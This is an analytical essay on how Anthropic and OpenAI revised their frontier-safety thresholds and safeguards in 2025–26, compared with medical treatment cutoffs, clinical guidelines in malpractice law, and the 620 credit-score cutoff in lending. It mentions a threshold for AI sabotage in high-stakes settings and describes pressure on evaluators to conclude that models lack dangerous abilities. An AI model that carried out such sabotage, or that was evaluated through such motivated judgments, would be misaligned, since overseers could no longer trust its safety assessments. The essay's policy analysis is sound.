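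In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It had made the promise to address an obvious weakness of its 2023 policy, which left the upper levels mostly undefined. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, while still promising in its policy to give details of level 4 "in a future update".

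The change of 14 May 2025 was to a safeguard, not a capability threshold, but it affected what Anthropic had to do for the same release. Level 3 security is supposed to stop people outside governments from stealing a model's weights. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to stop. The new footnote excluded every sophisticated insider, such as a skilled employee with authorised access, and every insider working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the standard.

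Anthropic argued that such insiders had little effect on the danger. It said that a novice who wants help with a weapon is more likely to get it by jailbreaking the public model than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a single thief could publish the weights for everyone.

Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at the time, gives a more practical explanation. Some staff believed Anthropic was trying to stop even skilled employees with access to the weights from stealing them, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had always thought the goal was less ambitious. The footnote settled the disagreement in favour of the standard Anthropic could meet by its release date. Anthropic may have been right about the danger, but it would have had the same reason to adopt the footnote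 if it had been wrong.

### The end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of the policy ended this commitment. Anthropic now lists what it thinks every developer should do at each threshold, and separately what it plans to do itself. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

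Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

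The same version replaced the threshold for automated AI research. The old threshold was the ability to do one entry-level researcher's job, and two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that confidently ruling it out for Claude Opus 4.6 was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. By April, the ability to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost also counted. A model could cross the old threshold long before it came near either new one.

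Anthropic was already doing what the old threshold required, so crossing it would not have stopped a release, though the timing looks bad. A new threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings covers part of the same danger, and a model could reach it much earlier. The higher thresholds were harder to meet because they required security against theft by governments. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross them within two years.

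Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, so the difficulty with Opus 4.6 did not prompt it. He considers the old commitments a design mistake and says Anthropic always had the right to revise them, but he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

### Pressure not to find a crossing

Karnofsky mainly objects that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. He saw no way to protect the weights against governments within two years except pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would have required something like this. The company would have suffered badly, and Karnofsky expected little public benefit, because weak evidence of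 danger would not have persuaded anyone else to stop.

Everyone involved in the determination knew this. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable determinations, but he felt it and wanted to remove it.

Such pressure can bias an evaluation even if nobody lies. Evaluators have to decide how much weight to give an ambiguous test, which staff to interview again, and whether a model's weaknesses matter more than its strengths. If they resolve each doubt slightly in the company's favour, they can conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold through decisions that each look defensible. A harsher penalty for crossing a threshold can therefore make it less effective, because people have a stronger reason to conclude that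 no model has crossed it.

By the earlier arithmetic, a pause can also be a bad idea even if the danger is real. Suppose a pause by one company loses 20 units of value but prevents only 5 units of harm, because rivals soon release similar models. B, the net benefit of acting when the danger is real, is then 5 − 20 = −15. No probability of danger would justify the pause, and a company that had promised to pause would be right to withdraw the promise.

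This conclusion depends on two estimates that the company has an interest in getting wrong. The first is how much harm it would prevent by pausing alone, and a company that wants to continue will easily believe it would prevent very little. The second is how much the pause would cost society, which is less than it would cost the company because much of the lost revenue would go to competitors. Anthropic would reply that a more careless developer would take its place, which would be worse for everyone.

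Karnofsky's remedy was to let the company admit that a model was dangerous without having to shut down its main business. There has been some sign of greater candour since then. In September, for example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known weapons. But the safeguards for that threshold had been in place for over a year, so the admission had little consequence for the company.

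The AI research threshold is a harder test because crossing it can still lead to a delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its competitors at that level have stronger protections. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February, and both changes made it harder to cross.

On 2 April, days before the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic specified that to meet the threshold, AI must double the rate of progress in what models can do. Readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier because twice the research effort may produce much less than twice the progress.

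The July change added a comparison with past progress. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI progress used to run at 10 points a year and still does, but would have slowed to 5 without AI's help. AI has doubled the pace, so the April wording could count this as a crossing if automation was the cause. The July wording does not, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and that steady progress might simply continue. That reason is coherent, but under the July wording AI could be responsible for half of all progress in the field without the company having to declare a crossing.

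### Crossed on a literal reading

In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview met its threshold for novel weapons on a "very literal reading". The threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Strong scientific models help experts with many kinds of work, so one could plausibly fit that wording. Anthropic nonetheless judged Mythos Preview less dangerous than the models it had meant the threshold to cover.

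Seven weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now has to substitute for scarce world-class experts, which is much more than helping a team that already has some. The rewrite also lowered the required level of harm, from damage far beyond COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. The first change made the threshold harder to cross and the second made it easier, but the first was to the part that Mythos Preview had put in question. In September, Anthropic found that the more capable Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the new threshold, though it would presumably have crossed the old one on an equally literal reading.

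The policy attached the same fairly modest consequences to the threshold before and after May. Anthropic could have accepted the literal reading without much disruption, so fear of a ruinous pause cannot explain this change. It may have thought that the old wording described the wrong thing, though it could also have wanted to avoid announcing that its model had crossed a threshold for weapons worse than a pandemic.

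Mowshowitz has predicted that companies will change a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and will act on a danger that alarms them even if it meets no threshold. Anthropic did both within two months, when it rewrote the weapons threshold and withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at cyberattack, for which Anthropic had no threshold.

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyberattack as an ability under study and mentioned the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic planned to work out a threshold and safeguards in a later version. Version 3 of the policy has neither the list nor a cyberattack threshold. It took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, since work on the rewrite had begun much earlier. Anthropic restricted the model even without a cyberattack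 threshold.

If Mowshowitz is right, staff decide what is dangerous and then adjust the thresholds to match. This may produce good decisions as long as staff are alarmed and executives listen to them. But a threshold is most useful when staff are under pressure to feel reassured, and a company loses that protection if it rewrites the threshold whenever it conflicts with their judgment.

### OpenAI's revisions

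In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its 2023 limits on release and development with the High and Critical thresholds. Fortune (2025) described the change as a loosening, because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas it had previously refused to release any rated above medium.

The two rules are more similar than they sound, because the 2023 scores used for release decisions took safeguards into account and the 2025 thresholds do not. A model at the High level today might therefore have been rated "medium" under the old rules and been eligible for release.

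The standard for safeguards changed more. Under the old rule, they had to bring the model down to a level that OpenAI had described publicly. Now OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety committee, has to be satisfied that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had a good reason to stop rescoring models with their safeguards on, since it considered that test flawed, and it promised dedicated reports on how well the safeguards work in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But outsiders no longer have a fixed description to compare the result against.

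OpenAI more clearly loosened its thresholds when it removed the one for persuasion. It had rated recent models such as GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, one step below the rating that would have blocked a release. It now handles the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. None of these requires OpenAI to hold back a model that reaches a given level of ability.

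Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. OpenAI had dropped persuasion voluntarily, but in May 2026 it included harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, in a separate Frontier Governance Framework written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

OpenAI did not loosen its Critical threshold for cyberattack when a model reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called that threshold "extremely high" and warned that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could carry out attacks alone. OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold less than 17 months after publishing it.

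By then, the company had already announced that it was rewriting the framework, following the breach and the first warning about Astra (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It could have waited to judge Astra by the new version, but two weeks later it applied the existing wording and accepted the stricter finding. This is the best evidence in this record against the suspicion that companies always move a threshold to keep a model from crossing it.

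The planned revision also seems to tighten the rules for models still in training or testing, where the Hugging Face breach had exposed a gap. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

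OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It describes isolated environments for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protections against misuse after release. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will keep the High and Critical thresholds.

### The case for changing the rules

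The first thresholds were guesses about systems nobody had built. Their designers did not know which abilities would arrive first, how well tests would measure them, or which safeguards would be feasible. Karnofsky says he always expected to revise the first policy, and that he would have proposed a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred.

A company can also use an outdated rule to protect itself from criticism. Karnofsky warns that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. The company could then report full compliance while its safety team spent months on a minor danger. His doubts about Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights suggest a similar problem.

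Karnofsky would prefer goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks were such a goal, and the company built them. Security against governments was so far out of reach that staff had little idea what to do next, and planning for it lost the urgency of the earlier work. Since February, Anthropic has published a roadmap of safety goals that it aims to meet, without promising to stop if it fails. Karnofsky admits that this may be a weaker incentive.

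Both companies also announced their changes. Anthropic keeps every past version online, with a changelog and, for most of the smaller revisions, a marked-up copy. Quietly stretching the meaning of "significantly help" would have been easier than rewriting the threshold in public, and much harder for outsiders to notice. A company that wanted only to protect itself might have left its promise to pause in place for the sake of its reputation, then broken it when it applied.

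### Timing, direction and approval

We can't tell from timing alone whether these changes were honest. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and developers now release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a launch. The closest cases still deserve suspicion. Anthropic added the insider footnote eight days before announcing that it had met the standard, which would have left little time for new security work if it had chosen the stricter reading.

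If the early thresholds were honest guesses, some should have been too strict and others too lenient, and companies should have revised them in both directions. Companies did add new thresholds, but these restrict a company little while its models are far from reaching them. When companies changed a threshold that a model was approaching, they mostly raised it. The main exception is Anthropic's weapons threshold, in which the company lowered the level of harm.

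This could still be honest if the designers had deliberately been cautious, but then companies should be able to point to evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Anthropic made roughly that claim about self-replication in 2024, though its changelog gives only a judgment, without data. When it dropped its promise to pause, it argued instead that it would do little good if it paused by itself, which could be true however dangerous the models were.

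The people who approve the changes are not fully independent either. At Anthropic, the two officials who decide whether to release a model also propose the changes. The board has to approve the changes, but the outside trustees it consults cannot veto a looser threshold. When OpenAI announced its 2025 rewrite, it did not say who had approved it.

A company that rewrites a threshold could judge its next few models by both the old and new wording. Readers would then know whether the revision changed any conclusions, and the company could explain why the new ones were better.

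## What have guidelines and treatment cutoffs done in medicine?

Doctors have used written cutoffs and guidelines for decades, and they treat enough patients that researchers can sometimes measure a cutoff's effects. At least one well-studied cutoff changed how hospitals treat newborns, though economists disagree about how many lives it saved. Guidelines have protected doctors in court less than their supporters hoped, and patients' lawyers have also cited them.

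### The 1,500-gram line

A baby who weighs less than 1,500 grams at birth has "very low birth weight". Hospitals treat these babies more intensively, sometimes because a protocol requires it and sometimes as a rule of thumb. But a baby of 1,490 grams is hardly different from one of 1,510, so if babies just under the cutoff get more care and survive more often, the care is probably the reason. Economists call comparing cases just above and below a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

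Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2010) applied it to American births between 1983 and 2002, and to hospital records from five states, in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*. Hospitals spent about $4,000 more on babies just under the line than on those just over it, whose care cost $40,000 on average. The babies under the line were also about one percentage point less likely to die within a year, compared with a death rate of 5.5% just above it. Lighter babies normally die more often, so the difference in weight can't explain this. Almond and colleagues estimated that the extra care cost about $550,000 per life saved, assuming that the recorded spending captured everything the label changed.

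The comparison works only if the babies on either side of the line are otherwise alike. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues found in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs* (2010) that they were not, because of how hospitals weighed them. Precise scales cost more, and hospitals recorded weights less precisely for babies whose mothers were not white or had little education. These babies also tended to be less healthy. Babies recorded at round weights, such as exactly 1,500 grams or a whole number of ounces, were therefore disproportionately in poor health.

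Only babies under 1,500 grams fall below the cutoff, so those recorded at exactly 1,500 grams or at 53 ounces (1,503 grams) count as above it. Both groups raised the death rate just above the cutoff, which would make the extra care seem to help babies below the cutoff even if it did nothing.

To check for this, Barreca and colleagues repeated the analysis at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000. Babies just below almost all of these weights seemed to survive more often, and the result at 1,500 did not stand out. When the researchers excluded babies with rounded weights, or adjusted for the rounding, the effect at 1,500 grams fell almost to zero. Their working paper concluded that the classification had no effect on infant deaths. The published version, *Saving Babies?* (Barreca, Guldi and colleagues, 2011), more cautiously described the original estimates as "highly sensitive"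 to the babies closest to the cutoff, which weakened confidence in them.

Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, replied that the estimated benefit shrank without those babies but was still large. Most of the benefit came from hospitals they classed as low-quality, where the estimate was similar with or without the disputed babies. Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013), in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*, used the same weight cutoff in Chile and Norway and found that children who received the extra care died less often and later did better at school. American record-keeping therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

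I think the cutoff probably saves some lives, although the American data can't show how many. Barreca and colleagues accepted that treatment differed at the cutoff and disputed only the effect on survival, so the evidence is stronger that the cutoff changed decisions than that it improved them. If the benefit is concentrated in weaker hospitals, that would also fit the earlier calculation, in which a rule helps most where people would otherwise decide badly.

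### A guideline as evidence

A clinical practice guideline recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition, and usually comes from a medical society or a public body. A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the care fell below a legal standard, which is broadly what competent doctors would do in similar circumstances. A guideline can serve as evidence of that standard but does not define it. Tan, a professor of medicine who has also taught law, wrote in *Internal Medicine News* that guidelines may "meet, exceed, or even fall below" the standard, and that both sides have to bring experts to establish what it is.

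In a malpractice case, a doctor can cite a guideline to show that the treatment was reasonable, and the patient's lawyer can cite one that the doctor didn't follow. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) reviewed 259 malpractice claims opened at two insurers between 1990 and 1992. Guidelines played a part in only 17. Lawyers used them against the doctor in 12 cases and in the doctor's defence in four.

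The researchers also surveyed malpractice lawyers, and 578 replied. They said that once a suit began, guidelines were likely to count against the doctor in 54% of cases and for the doctor in about 23%. But they also said that a guideline favouring the doctor discouraged them from suing at all. A count of lawsuits leaves out the suits that were never filed, so guidelines probably protected doctors more than the 12-to-four split suggests.

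### Maine's experiment

In 1990 Maine tried to make this protection more certain. *Maine's Medical Liability Demonstration Project* (Smith, 2011) describes a law that let participating doctors defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed an approved guideline. Smith was executive vice president of the Maine Medical Association, which had helped create the project.

Committees that included doctors, insurers and patients developed 19 guidelines for four specialties, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations. One of the two emergency medicine guidelines covered neck x-rays. Doctors often x-rayed the neck of anyone who arrived from a car crash strapped to a board, because they feared a lawsuit if they missed a fracture. But a conscious patient with no neck pain and no sign of nerve damage is extremely unlikely to have a neck fracture. The guideline specified when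 an x-ray was necessary, so that doctors could safely skip it otherwise.

Doctors could cite a guideline in their defence, but a patient could not use a doctor's failure to follow one as evidence unless the doctor had raised it first. According to *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges*, at least 90% of eligible doctors in each of the four specialties enrolled. The law applied to treatment from 1992, but no doctor used the defence in a Maine court over the next eight years, and the state let the project expire.

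Smith thinks the main reason was that the 19 guidelines covered too little of medicine, perhaps 1% to 2% of cases by his rough estimate. Defence lawyers also doubted that anyone could write a guideline broad enough for the profession to accept and narrow enough to fit a particular case, and they worried that a jury would think less of a doctor who seemed to practise from a checklist. The lawyer and the insurer, rather than the doctor whom the law was meant to reassure, decided whether to use the defence.

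Smith does not consider the project a failure, because it distributed the guidelines widely and many specialty leaders believed this improved care. He gives no figures on whether emergency doctors ordered fewer neck x-rays. Those figures would have tested the law better than the number of court cases, because the protection could have changed how doctors practised even if they never needed to use it.

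Broader coverage might not have helped doctors much either. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) examined malpractice claims in Oregon, dated by Healthcare Dive to between 2002 and 2009, to see what would have changed if the state had protected doctors who followed guidelines. Of the 970 claims, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2014), doctors would have won only three that they lost. Another 14 would probably have gone against the doctor, because the harm came from not following a guideline. The figure of 14 presumably assumes that patients could use the guidelines too, which Maine's law mostly prevented.

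### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of malpractice law in 2024. Restatements summarise and sometimes try to improve the law, but courts are free to ignore them. Under section 6(b) of the new restatement, evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find the care acceptable. That evidence is not conclusive, and the patient can bring an expert to dispute it.

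*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) illustrates the rule with breast cancer screening. A US panel of experts advises that women at ordinary risk don't need a mammogram more than once every two years. Suppose a doctor discusses this with a patient and they agree to wait. Then, 20 months after her last scan, she learns she has advanced cancer. She sues, and her expert testifies that she should have had a scan every year. The doctor can put the panel's guideline before the jury as a defence, without hiring another expert to say that the care was reasonable.

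If the patient has no expert, only an American Cancer Society recommendation for yearly scans, she does not have enough to win under the restatement. Competent doctors often disagree, so a doctor who follows one respectable guideline has probably acted acceptably, and one who departs from it may be following another. Guidelines also often describe ideal care, but the law requires only competent care.

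Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that this lets doctors use guidelines to defend themselves but doesn't let patients use them against doctors. They argue that no court has ever treated guidelines this way, that many guidelines involve conflicts of interest, and that some are attempts to help defendants in court. They also object to letting the medical profession set the standard by which courts judge it. Hall answers that patients can still use guidelines to support an expert's testimony, and that the experts lawyers pick for a trial can be biased too.

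Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Stewart and Peck are prominent plaintiffs' lawyers, and Hall helped write the restatement. Hall cites a federal appeals court opinion that gave heavy weight to a Medicare payment rule when deciding whether a supervising doctor had to examine a patient personally. But the court upheld the finding of negligence on other grounds, so the case only weakly supports the new rule.

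I find Hall's reasoning convincing for a single guideline, but it gives medical societies a reason to write lenient ones. Judges recognised this problem in *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, where they rejected guidelines that would have limited the liability of the issuing organisations' own members. They thought the writers had "moved away from disinterested scientific inquiry and into litigation policy".

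It is too early to know how courts will apply section 6(b). Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on what doctors customarily do. The US Supreme Court has cited the restatement (American Law Institute, *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*, 2026), but in a free-speech case about conversion therapy that did not test the rule on guidelines.

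### When a doctor departs from a guideline

A doctor who thinks a guideline is wrong for a particular patient can depart from it but should write down why. A useful note includes how the patient differs, the alternatives the doctor considered and what the patient agreed to. In the neck x-ray example, a doctor who orders one for a conscious patient without neck pain might record that the patient was drunk and might not have felt the injury. Another expert can check that reason against the rest of the medical record. "I always order x-rays after a crash" would apply to every crash patient, so it amounts to rejecting the guideline.

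The date of the note also matters, because a bad result can't have influenced an explanation the doctor wrote before anyone knew how the patient would do. The note gives an expert something specific to assess, though it does not prove that the choice was right.

The restatement allows such choices. Markus, who summarised it for emergency doctors, writes that failing to follow a guideline does not by itself establish negligence, and that courts should consider the resources available to the doctor. A rural hospital, for example, may have no specialist to call. Hall compares departing from a guideline to prescribing a drug for a use the US regulator has not approved, which doctors often do for good reasons. A patient who sues over such a prescription needs an expert to show that it was unreasonable.

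It is much harder to find out whether departures from guidelines help patients on average. In the Oregon claims where doctors had departed from guidelines, reviewers judged that following them would have avoided the harm in 63.1% of cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*. That suggests many of these departures were mistakes. KevinMD puts the number of avoidable cases at 41, which implies about 65 claims involving departures.

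But malpractice claims exclude almost every departure from guidelines that went well, because patients rarely sue when they recover. The 63.1% therefore can't be the share of all departures that cause harm. A fairer study would compare similar patients whose doctors did and did not follow the same guideline, though this would be difficult because doctors depart from guidelines more often when a patient is unusual.

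Malpractice claims are also a poor way to detect departures in the cautious direction. An unnecessary x-ray costs money and exposes the patient to radiation, but few patients would sue over one. Doctors call it defensive medicine when they order such care mainly to avoid being sued. It resembles the defensive decisions that German managers admitted to.

Guidelines can counter this by recommending restraint, as Maine's did for neck x-rays, but only if doctors trust courts to respect them. Hall cites an account of a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution with a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors who hear of such a case have a reason to order the test whatever the guideline recommends, because they may expect to be blamed in the rare case where not testing goes wrong.

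### What carries over to AI

AI companies face the same drafting problem that worried Maine's defence lawyers. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help", for example, was too broad to settle whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold. A narrower rule would be easier to apply but would cover fewer dangers, just as 19 guidelines left most of medicine uncovered.

AI companies could document overrides the way doctors document departures from guidelines. Before releasing a model despite a worrying test result, a company could record which feature of the model or its safeguards makes the usual response unnecessary. "The tests are imperfect" would not be enough, because that is true of every model. The company could also record its reasons when it chooses a stricter response than usual.

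The protection a guideline gives a doctor carries over much less well to AI thresholds, because the treating doctor usually did not write the guideline. The people who did may favour their profession, but they wrote it without knowing which patient would later sue. An AI company writes its own threshold, often while developing the models the threshold will cover. If a medical society's interest in protecting its members can make a guideline untrustworthy, a company's threshold deserves at least as much suspicion when the company cites it in its own defence.

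American courts also defer to professions more than to industries. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices, so following common practice did not excuse the defendant. Hall accepts this rule for ordinary businesses and argues for an exception only for doctors. AI developers have no licensing board or agreed body of professional knowledge comparable to medicine's, so a court would have less reason to treat the industry's usual tests as proof of reasonable care.

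Medical guidelines can also draw on trials with many patients, whose results often arrive within months or a few years. Researchers can at least discover when the evidence is poor, as Barreca and colleagues did by examining how hospitals rounded birth weights. AI companies release only a few major models a year, and the harm they most want to prevent may never happen. The closest equivalent to babies on either side of 1,500 grams is probably Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together with different safeguards. If nobody ever uses either model in an attack, that won't show whether the extra filters on Opus 4 prevented one.

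## What did credit score cutoffs do to lending decisions?

Lenders can check their cutoffs against results much more easily than AI companies can, because a lender makes thousands of loans and usually knows within two years which borrowers have fallen behind. Even so, economists disagree about the best-known lending cutoff in the United States, a credit score of 620. Loans to borrowers who scored just above 620 defaulted more often than loans to those who scored just below it.

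### The score and the line

A credit score uses a person's borrowing history to rank how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments. The most common American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning less risk. It is based on factors such as missed payments and outstanding debts, but not income or savings. A cutoff is the score below which a lender normally refuses credit.

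Lenders adopted credit scores because they are fast, cheap and consistent, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual for bank examiners at the FDIC, a US regulator. The chapter's text dates from 2007. To set a cutoff, a lender weighs the revenue from approving more people against the extra defaults, which it estimates from a chart of how many past borrowers at each score defaulted. If the chart predicts that 1 in 20 borrowers will default and 5 in 20 do, the lender can correct the chart or raise the cutoff. The cutoff is therefore an action threshold like the one in Pauker and Kassirer's formula, but the lender can estimate the probabilities from earlier borrowers.

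A cutoff can also bind the lender. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) gives the example of a bank that offers cards to people with scores of at least 700. If someone's score drops from 780 to 704 before they accept, the bank still has to give them a card. If it drops to 695, the bank can probably refuse, but only because it set the minimum in advance.

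### Just above and just below 620

In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution with borrowers whose credit scores were below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) reports that private investors in riskier mortgages later used 620 as a rule of thumb. These investors bought loans through securitisation, in which a firm pools loans and sells investors a claim on the payments. A lender that has sold a loan usually loses little if the borrower stops paying.

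Keys and colleagues tested whether this made lenders careless by comparing borrowers on either side of the line, the same method economists applied to birth weights. Comparing sold loans with unsold ones would not have settled the question, because the two groups of borrowers might have differed. Someone who scores 621, however, is almost the same risk as someone who scores 619 and, if anything, should default slightly less often.

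Their sample contained more than a million subprime home loans (loans to borrowers outside the standard market) that lenders issued and sold between 2001 and 2006. They focused on low-documentation loans, whose borrowers supplied little or no proof of income. On average, about twice as many of these loans went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below it, although the number of Americans at each score changes smoothly. The researchers concluded that loans above 620 were easier to sell.

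The loans above the line also performed worse. Loans to borrowers with scores of 620 to 624 were 10% to 25% more likely to default than loans to borrowers with scores of 615 to 619, after the researchers adjusted for the interest rate, the size of the loan relative to the home's value and the borrower's neighbourhood. About 5% of low-documentation loans defaulted, so the difference was between half a percentage point and one point.

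Keys and colleagues attributed this to the limited information investors had. An investor buying a pool of loans sees the credit scores and interest rates, but not whether a loan officer checked that a borrower's job was secure. A lender has a reason to check a borrower who scores 619, because it might have to keep the loan. It has less reason to check one who scores 621, because it can probably sell the loan, and most of the benefit of checking would go to the investor.

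Two further results fit this explanation. Fully documented loans had a similar cutoff at 600, with twice as many loans above it as below, but defaults did not differ significantly between the two sides. These borrowers had documented their income and assets, so a careless lender had less to miss. The researchers also found a gap of about 15% among independent lenders, which did not keep loans, so the gap there could not have come from lenders keeping their best loans and selling the rest.

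### Whose rule was it?

In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) agree that lenders examined applicants less carefully above 620, but attribute this to the lenders' own screening rules. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then built these cutoffs into software that most lenders used, including for loans they meant to keep. A borrower at 619 was more likely than one at 620 to get a "refer" result, after which a loan officer might collect more information or hold an interview. If the lender approved the loan, it could still sell it.

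Bubb and Kaufman use a small model to show why a lender might want such a line even if it never sold a loan. Suppose a closer look costs c, as a fraction of the loan, and catches a share s of the people who would default. Let p be the probability that an applicant would default without repaying anything. A closer look is worth its cost when

ps > c, which is the same as p > c/s.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigating an applicant costs 2% of the loan and catches half of those who would default. The lender should then investigate anyone with more than a 4% chance of defaulting. Of 1,000 applicants just on the risky side of that line, about 40 would default. The lender catches 20 of them and lends to the other 980, of whom about 2% default. It lends to all 1,000 applicants just on the safe side without investigating, and 4% default. Borrowers on the safe side therefore default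 at twice the rate, even though the lender hasn't sold any of the loans.

The original study's main data covered only loans that lenders had sold, so they showed that the number of sold loans jumped at a score of 620, but not that lenders sold a larger share of their loans above that score. Bubb and Kaufman used records of both sold and unsold loans from 2003 to 2007. They counted a loan as in default if a payment was at least 61 days late within the first three years.

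| Type of loan | Score | Jump in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy | 620 | 3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy | 660 | 2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Too large for them to buy | 620 | 3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Too large for them to buy | 660 | 3.2 points | Not significant |

Defaults rose at both scores, while the share of loans sold hardly changed except for a small rise among large loans at 620. In 2008 and 2009, after private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages, defaults still jumped at 620, though by less. Bubb and Kaufman then applied the original method to loans that lenders had kept. At 620, the number of these loans rose by about 40% and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By the original reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders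 careless.

Keys and colleagues replied that the new data mixed two separate markets. They said that only private investors had followed the 620 rule, and only for low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the smaller loans had belonged at different times to private investors and to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone, because a lender that asks for fewer documents is already screening less. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig nevertheless found effects of resale on low-documentation subprime loans, using data that included loans the banks had kept.

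Evidence from two states does not settle the matter. Georgia and New Jersey briefly had strict lending laws that deterred investors, and the jump in sold loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force. Keys and colleagues' explanation predicts extra defaults above 620 before and after that period, but they found none in those states. Bubb and Kaufman add that the laws restricted risky lending directly, and that lenders in their data did not sell a smaller share of loans while the laws applied.

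Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about the 620 cutoff. Lenders had instructions to screen borrowers differently at that score, so we cannot use a jump in defaults there to measure the effect of resale. Resale may still have made lenders careless in ways we can't detect by comparing loans on either side of this cutoff.

Both sides accept that lenders looked less closely at applicants who had passed the cutoff and approved some bad loans as a result. They disagree about whether this was a sensible way to save money. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, lenders skip a closer look when it would cost more than it saved, whereas Keys and colleagues argue that lenders skip it because someone else will bear the loss.

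### Keeping track of overrides

Lenders sometimes depart from their own cutoffs. US regulators call approving an applicant below the cutoff a low-side override, and refusing one above it a high-side override. If a bank approves 20 of the 400 applicants below its cutoff and refuses 60 of the 600 above it, its low-side override rate is 5% and its high-side rate is 10%.

In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to track overrides by reason. The reason might be information the score leaves out (such as a large deposit), a special policy for certain applications, or an employee's gut feeling. The OCC wanted banks to measure the results of each kind of override and phase out those they could not show to be effective.

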